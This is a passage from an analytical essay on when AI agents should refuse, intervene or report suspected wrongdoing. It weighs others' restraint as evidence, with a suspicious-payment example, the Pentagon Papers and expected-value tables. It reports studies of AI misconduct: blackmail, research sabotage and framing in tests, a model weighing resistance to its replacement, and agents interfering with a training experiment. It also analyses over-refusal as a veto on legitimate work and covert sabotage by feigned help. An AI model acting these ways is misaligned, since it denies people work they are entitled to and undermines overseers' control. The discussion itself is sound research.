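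Others' restraint affects the agent's wording more often than its decision. If it is 80% confident of theft, the agent might write that the payment looks like theft and that somebody should secure the records. At 37%, it would do better to ask what the payment was for. It should also keep its evidence separate from the amount it lowered its confidence because of the managers' silence. If it reports only that it is 37% confident, a compliance officer who knows that the managers never complained may lower that figure again, counting their silence twice. The agent can avoid this by listing what it found in the ledger and then adding that three managers had access and apparently didn't object.

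A flat rule against alerting outsiders also changes which kind of silence is informative. Peers may still question their users, so if the agent can see from records that none did, it has learned something about how the payment looked to them.

Developers can train models to object and then accept the decision. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses to fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach a goal by unethical means. Training on ordinary well-behaved responses cut misconduct in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes from 22% to 15%. They then generated the responses with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The best version, which told the model to admit uncertainty, avoid deception, argue loudly against rules it found unjust and leave the final decision to humans, reduced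 misconduct to about 3%. Because the instruction combined several ideas, the result doesn't show how much the deference to humans contributed. The tests also didn't measure whether the model still raised concerns when it should.

Kutasov and colleagues print a sample of reasoning from a related experiment that suggests why this matters. A model facing replacement considered telling management that the timetable seemed rushed. It hesitated because a senior figure had endorsed the decision and the security team knew about it, and it chose to comply. The endorsement was a good reason not to resist, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about the timetable, since mentioning it would have had almost no downside.

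### When refusal becomes a veto

An agent that is not allowed to intervene can often still decline to help. An open refusal is usually the mildest form of dissent, because the user can explain what the agent has misunderstood or give the work to someone else. If the agent instead pretends to help and does the job badly, the user can do neither.

Refusal becomes spoiling when nobody else can do the work. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a dead god. The ruler of the underworld promised to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. One refusal can also stop a project that needs five independent agents to cooperate. If the project has a value of +1 and each agent refuses when it estimates the value to be below zero, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58%, the same as the chance that at least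 one of five wrongly takes a harmful step.

Copies of a single model create a veto in another way, even when each copy does nothing more drastic than decline. Suppose a town has 20 accountants, each with an independent 16% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless job. A client refused by one can try another, and the chance that all 20 refuse is negligible. If all 20 rely on copies of one model that reach the same verdict, that chance rises to 16%, and a refused client can't find anyone else in town to do the job.

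In such a case, other people's willingness to proceed is evidence against refusing, and the arithmetic is the same as for silence. If three colleagues have examined a payment and done their part in processing it, and they had the same chances of refusing as the silent managers had of raising the alarm, the agent's confidence that it should refuse falls from 80% to 37%. The threshold for refusing is also stricter. Where a project needs four agents to cooperate, each should refuse only if it estimates the project's value to be below −1, rather than below zero.

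The usual doubts about the others apply here too, since employees who processed the payment may have feared for their jobs or seen only their own part of it. The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on whether the payment can be made another way. If a bookkeeper can process it by hand in ten minutes, the agent can reasonably refuse on a moderate suspicion. If refusing means that 200 people go unpaid, the agent needs much better grounds, and it can no longer assume that holding back is certainly permissible, which Matheson's principle of moral caution requires.

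OpenAI kept this risk small in the 2025 Model Spec by telling models to refuse only when its chain of command required it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* raises the possibility that an agent should carry out a harmful instruction and report it afterwards, since refusing might warn the person who gave it, but leaves the question open. A single copy of a model also rarely knows whether thousands of others are refusing the same kind of work. The developer can count the refusals and ask the people affected whether they found help elsewhere.

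## Warranted interventions that the remedies would prevent

Every remedy described so far prevents some interventions that would have done good. A developer can count refusals, but these missed interventions usually leave no trace.

Those losses are likely to occur where they matter most. If most people tolerate a wrong, many of them have seen it and left it alone, so an agent that looks for restraint will find plenty. It will be least willing to act against the practices that a company, a profession or a country has grown used to. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if one "backtests" their principle, by asking what would have happened if people had always followed it, the result may not be favourable. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed.

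### The Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg is their main example. As Kobrick (2019) recounts in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara commissioned a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. It ran to 47 volumes, and the Defense Department made only 15 copies. Ellsberg, an analyst who had written much of the section on the Kennedy years, read the whole study in 1969 and began to photocopy it. He urged Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to read it, and he gave excerpts to several members of Congress who opposed the war. None of them agreed to release it. In March 1971 he gave his copies to a reporter at the New York Times, which began publishing in June. The articles reported that by September 1964, while President Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of restraint, his administration had decided that it would have to bomb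 North Vietnam.

Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the documents did not think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have expected to lose it, and the principle of conformity would have required him to stay silent.

The answer changes if Ellsberg treats the other insiders' silence as evidence and asks what caused it. In *Dan Ellsberg's Parting Plea* (2023), he recalls that the insiders "all knew it was wrong" to lie about the war, and wishes that he had released documents himself in 1964. On this account, his own silence in those years didn't mean he favoured secrecy. But this is one man's memory of his colleagues' beliefs, and people can condemn a lie without favouring a leak. Some of the silence also reflected sincere support for the war. Kobrick describes Ellsberg as an ardent supporter who tried to rejoin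 the Marines in 1965 and developed serious doubts only in 1967. By then McNamara too had concluded that the United States should withdraw, and he didn't publish anything either.

Suppose Ellsberg was 80% confident that he should leak the study, and 30 other people had read it. If each had a 50% chance of leaking it when that was warranted and a 5% chance when it was not, their silence should have cut his confidence to almost nothing. But people who leak top-secret documents risk prison, so the chances may have been much lower. If they were 2% and 0.5%, his confidence should have fallen only to 72%, and he could have given his colleagues' silence its proper weight and still gone to the newspaper. The imagined vote would have stopped him only if he counted each silent colleague as a vote against leaking.

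The good the leak did is harder to judge. The Supreme Court voted six to three to let the newspapers keep publishing, but it ruled only that the government had not justified a ban. The White House then set up a unit to stop leaks. Two of its members later planned the Watergate burglary, and the cover-up ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Ellsberg could not have foreseen that when he copied the papers, so it is weak evidence of how good his judgement was.

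### Testing the principle against history

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that lone action may look better in hindsight than it was, because its successes have been more extreme, though less frequent, than its failures. That is plausible, but it isn't enough to defend the principle. If nine failures each do 1 unit of harm and a single success does 20 units of good, the ten attempts together do 11 units of net good, and a rule that prevented all of them would do net harm. The reply works only if people have also forgotten much of the damage. But they have also forgotten, or never learned of, the wrongs that nobody exposed, and these would count in favor of lone action. A list of famous dissidents therefore can't show whether lone action has done more good than harm.

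They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a wider vote that included people without access to the documents. Some polling supports this. In a survey from late June 1971 that Gallup (2021) republished, 57% of American adults had heard of the articles. Of those, 58% said the newspapers had done the right thing and about 30% said the wrong thing. But responses depended on the question. *The Polls* (1971) describes a Harris survey in which 70% agreed that newspapers should not publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security, while 58% agreed that people in a democracy need to hear the truth about how the country got into the war.

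Like the accounts agent with its shareholders, Ellsberg could only have guessed the result, because asking would have revealed the secret. A wider vote also does little to protect a minority. It helps when the victims of a wrong are not among the usual voters and are numerous enough to change the result. When most of the people affected benefit from the wrong or don't mind it, widening the vote only makes the majority larger.

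The last reply is the most useful because an agent or its developer can check whether it applies. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse may be real even if lone action has done good overall. Fear and deference may have held people back so strongly that the curse only brought the amount of lone action closer to the right level. Their example is scholars in past ages who deferred too much to authority. Science now rewards originality, so Bostrom and colleagues think the curse may be a greater danger there than it used to be.

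A group can therefore correct for the curse twice. Take four people who can each act alone, with the same errors as in the earlier examples. They do best if each acts only when their own estimate is above 1. Suppose that fear of punishment already makes them this cautious. They will miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time. If they then learn about the curse and raise their threshold to 2, they will miss it 50% of the time, while the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 falls only from 8.8% to 0.5%.

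AI agents have no career or pension to lose, so their restraint comes mainly from their training and instructions, and it may be stronger for some acts than others. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, agents interfered with the training experiment far more often than they tried to send confidential material outside the company. A developer with agents like these would have more reason to discourage interference than leaking.

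### A defence of acting alone

David Hornbein (2020) goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle for people who depart from the consensus. They already face the instinct to conform, loyalty to friends, punishments from lost promotions to execution and, above all, the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. His examples of beneficial lone action include Oskar Schindler; Harriet Tubman; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Hornbein also points out that the 2013 version of the curse paper included the remark that its principle could be seen to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that the 2016 version omits it.

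Most of these examples count against obeying a majority but not against treating restraint as evidence. Petrov had only minutes to decide, so he could learn very little from other people's inaction. Many of the people around Schindler and Tubman did nothing because they were afraid, took part in the wrong, or gave no weight to the victims' interests. Semmelweis is a harder case because other doctors with relevant expertise heard his argument and rejected it. They were wrong, but a careful agent in his position would have had to take their disagreement seriously.

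Hornbein accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for special caution, but he thinks people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. An episode that Bostrom and colleagues describe casts some doubt on this. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake, but a few well-meaning people were able to publish what those governments had kept secret.

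One reader who replied to Hornbein pointed out that the curse, as Bostrom and colleagues define it, requires everybody to be acting for the common good. Many of the officials who didn't leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so the model would not apply to them. This makes Ellsberg a much weaker counterexample, but it also narrows the principle. An agent that suspects its overseers of wrongdoing will often be unsure whether they are acting for the common good, and may be trying to find that out.

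Another reader proposed the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form their own opinions, because agreement among people who have thought independently is strong evidence, but they should draw on many opinions before doing anything important. The accounts agent could follow this rule by writing down its own assessment of the payment before looking at what anyone else did. The rule is less helpful once everyone has heard the dissenter and still does nothing, which was Ellsberg's situation by 1971.

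Another objection was that lone action does good until technology lets a single mistake cause permanent, worldwide damage. Someone replied that people in any age could claim their technology had reached that point. Both may be right, since a warning that was premature about gunpowder could still be correct about an engineered virus.

### Problems that nobody is paid to solve

Most of Hornbein's examples are of people who defied opposition, but a problem can also persist because the people who could solve it would gain nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky (2017) develops this point in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He starts from a joke in which an economist refuses to believe that a $20 bill on the pavement is real, because somebody would already have picked it up. That reasoning is silly on a quiet street, but a bill that has been lying for hours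 on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down.

The difference is how likely it is that somebody would have acted. If each passer-by has a 1% chance of picking up a real bill, there is a 90% chance that ten people will all leave it there, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that 1,000 people will. Yudkowsky compares the market in heavily traded shares to an even busier station. Thousands of skilled people look for mispriced shares because finding one can make them a fortune, and their trades correct the price. An amateur who thinks he has spotted an obvious error in that market should assume that he is mistaken.

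Few other institutions work like that. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors would earn no bonus if the economy grew faster, and nobody else had the power to change the policy. He therefore saw no reason to assume that the bank's experienced economists must be right, and sided with outside economists who criticised them.

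The outcome did not support him as well as he thought. He wrote that the economy had been shrinking in real terms and grew by 2.3% immediately after the bank changed course in 2013. Matthew Barnett uses official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) to show that Japan's economy had not been shrinking, apart from the global recession, and he finds no clear change in the trend after 2013. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023) adds that the bank tried from 2013 to 2022 to bring inflation to 2% by changing people's expectations, and failed. Barnett doesn't conclude that the bank was wrong to create more money, but the example no longer shows that an outsider can reliably tell when experts have made a mistake.

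A weaker version of Yudkowsky's point about incentives still holds after the correction. If officials would gain nothing by fixing a bad policy, their failure to change it is only weak evidence that the policy is good, and it isn't evidence that the policy is bad. The likelihood ratio is near 1, so the critic should remain about as confident as before, though the critic's original argument may still be poor.

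A better-supported example from later in his book concerns babies fed through a vein. Many developed liver disease on the standard American formula, which contained soybean oil. Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* checks what happened, relying mainly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital. Her colleagues found that a European formula made with fish oil prevented the disease in animals. They wrote almost 20 grant proposals and kept hearing that everyone knew the fats were not to blame. In 2004 they gave the formula to a dying baby, who recovered. The manufacturer saw little profit in seeking American approval for a cheap product that treated a rare disease. It did not apply until 2012, and approval came in 2018.

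Astral Codex Ten judges that the fish-oil formula was better and that hundreds to thousands of babies died preventable deaths in the meantime, though the best formal evidence for the formula was one small trial. Other hospitals' reasons for not using it had to do with grants, profits and paperwork, so a parent who asked about them would have learned very little about the formula. Still, Gura and her colleagues asked the regulator for permission to treat individual patients rather than defying anyone. The regulator approved their first request, for a child with a soy allergy, within 48 hours.

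Yudkowsky also describes his own experiment in treating his wife's severe winter depression. The small lamps that doctors recommend hadn't helped, so he hung 130 bright bulbs in their home. He could find no study of the idea, but he went ahead despite the argument that a good idea would already be standard practice, which he calls "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence". The bulbs cost about $600 and seemed to work, and he could have taken them down if they had failed. His example strongly supports ignoring other people's inaction when testing something cheap at home, but it gives much less support to emailing every shareholder about a suspected theft.

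The accounts agent should therefore ask who would gain by exposing the director. If the managers would gain nothing, their silence is weak evidence of his innocence. But the agent can find bad incentives in almost any organisation, and if it uses them to dismiss every silence, it will never learn anything from other people. It can guard against this by checking how people in the same positions have behaved before. If the managers have challenged other payments to directors despite having nothing to gain, their silence about this one deserves more weight.

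### Where the curse matters most

Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that it does little harm in much of ordinary life, because institutions have adapted to past mistakes. A single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but he thinks this is very unlikely because countries are used to negotiating over such things. Markets even depend on people who ignore the consensus. Most entrepreneurs pursue ideas that others consider worthless, and the others are probably right about most of them. The curse is therefore a fair warning to each entrepreneur, but society still benefits when they try. The Nordic right to roam has a similar logic, since it lets people act without approval where they can do little harm. srconstantin (2019), in *Against Multilateralism*, observes that anyone may walk across the countryside,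 including private land, without asking permission, as long as they don't disturb the natural environment.

Armstrong identifies three areas where such protection is missing:

- Tail risks are disasters that are very unlikely but extremely harmful. Some scientists who altered flu viruses to study them relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary research. There is little data on such disasters, so estimates of the danger differ widely, and the wider the disagreement, the worse the curse.
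- In weakly regulated fields, nobody catches a mistake after it happens. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution, so the designers of leaded petrol should have been far more careful.
- New technologies usually arrive before any rules do. A large technology company can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and if it is popular, governments may be unable to withdraw it even when it harms many others.

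In 2016 he placed future AI, but not the AI of that time, in all three areas. For an AI agent, the area in which it acts matters as well as the fact that it is an AI. An auditor would check an agent's report about a suspicious payment, but no one would provide a similar safeguard if the agent published the design of a dangerous virus because it thought the public should know.

Other people's restraint is also hardest to interpret in these three areas. If a danger is rare, new, or nobody's responsibility, few people will have considered it carefully, so their silence is weak evidence of whether intervention is justified. An agent should still be very cautious there because of the damage it could do if it is wrong, but it shouldn't take the silence as a sign that nothing is the matter.

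### Counting missed and mistaken interventions

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what a rule of standing down would gain and lose. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 suspicious cases, 100 of which warrant intervention, and it correctly judges 90% of those and 90% of the rest. If it acts on its own judgement, it intervenes in 90 cases where it should and in 90 where it should not.

Now suppose that the agent stands down whenever it knows that an informed person has declined to act. This happens in 30% of the warranted cases and 90% of the unwarranted ones, whether or not the agent has judged them correctly. The agent gives up 27 right interventions and avoids 81 wrong ones, leaving 63 right and 9 wrong. The rule pays if

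81 × cost of a wrong intervention > 27 × gain from a right one,

so a wrong intervention must cost more than a third of what a right one gains.

If people become complacent about real wrongs, informed people may decline to act in 80% of the warranted cases. The agent then misses 72 right interventions while avoiding the same 81 wrong ones, so the rule helps on balance only if the harm of a wrong intervention is more than about 0.89 times the benefit of a right one. The table also compares each policy with never intervening.

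| Policy | Right interventions | Wrong interventions | Better than acting on its own judgement if a wrong intervention costs | Better than never intervening if a wrong intervention costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on its own judgement | 90 | 90 | not applicable | less than the gain from a right one |
| Stand down for informed restraint | 63 | 9 | more than 0.33 of that gain | less than 7 times that gain |
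| The same, with complacent colleagues | 18 | 9 | more than 0.89 of that gain | less than 2 times that gain |

When colleagues are attentive, standing down is the best of the three policies across a range from a third of the gain to seven times the gain. Complacency narrows that range to between 0.89 and 2 times the gain.

The figures 0.33 and 0.89 equal the likelihood ratios of restraint (30% divided by 90%, and 80% divided by 90%) because an agent that has judged a case to warrant intervention is equally likely to be right or wrong, with 90 cases of each. In general, the rule does more good than harm when the harm of a wrong intervention, divided by the benefit of a right one, exceeds the odds that the agent is right multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Take the ratio of 0.33. If the agent judged 99% of cases correctly, it would make 99 right interventions and 9 wrong ones, and the harm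 of a wrong intervention would have to be more than 3.7 times the benefit of a right one. But if only 10 of the 1,000 cases warranted intervention, an agent that was right 90% of the time would make 9 right interventions and 99 wrong ones, and the harm would only have to exceed about 3% of the benefit.

These totals treat every right intervention as equally valuable, but the 27 that the rule prevents are not typical. In each, somebody understood a real wrong and let it continue, and these cases may include the most entrenched abuses. If each is worth three times as much as an ordinary right intervention, the agent gives up the equivalent of 81 ordinary ones to avoid 81 wrong interventions. The rule is then worthwhile only if a wrong intervention does more harm than an ordinary right one does good.

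### Irreversible steps and the cost of waiting

The balance also depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Suppose a wrong intervention does as much harm as a right one does good, so that the agent should hold back. If somebody could later repair four-fifths of the damage, the harm would fall to 0.2 times the benefit, and an agent with attentive colleagues should act on its own judgement. An accusation sent to every shareholder is hard to take back, whereas a bank can lift a temporary hold on a payment. Bostrom and colleagues note that even reversible mistakes do some harm, because people waste effort undoing them and may end up struggling against those who want to repeat them.

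Inaction can be irreversible too. In an article in Common Dreams (2011), Ellsberg wrote that he and others would have needed to release the documents before the escalation to stop it, "not five or seven, or even two, years after". He advised officials with similar knowledge not to wait for the next war to start.

Suppose an auditor could check the agent's case and catch every mistake, but justified alerts would lose some of their value during the delay. If the agent is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a wrong alert does half as much harm as a justified one does good, the agent should wait if the delay would destroy less than half of a justified alert's benefit. Waiting a week would lose almost none of that benefit if the theft ended last year, but waiting could lose most of it if the director is going to move the money abroad tonight. The agent needs evidence for that deadline, though,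 because an agent that is wrong about the theft may also be wrong about the urgency.

An agent that stands down may still be able to take a milder step, such as sending a query to an auditor. With attentive colleagues, it stands down in 108 of the cases it wanted to act on, and a quarter of those involve a real wrong. With complacent ones, it stands down in 153, and nearly half do. Suppose it sends a query each time, which recovers half the benefit of a missed intervention, and each needless query does a twentieth as much harm as a right intervention does good. With attentive colleagues, the rule is then worth following once the harm of a wrong intervention exceeds 0.22 of the benefit of a right one, compared with 0.33 without queries. With complacent colleagues, the threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.49.

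The benefit depends on whom the agent asks. If it asks only people who already tolerate the wrong, it may recover nothing, and the figure for complacent colleagues rises to 0.94. Ellsberg approached Kissinger and then members of Congress who opposed the war, but none of them released the papers. Trying the members of Congress first was reasonable, since they were outside the administration that was keeping the secret, but more than a year passed between when he began photocopying the papers and when he gave them to the newspaper.
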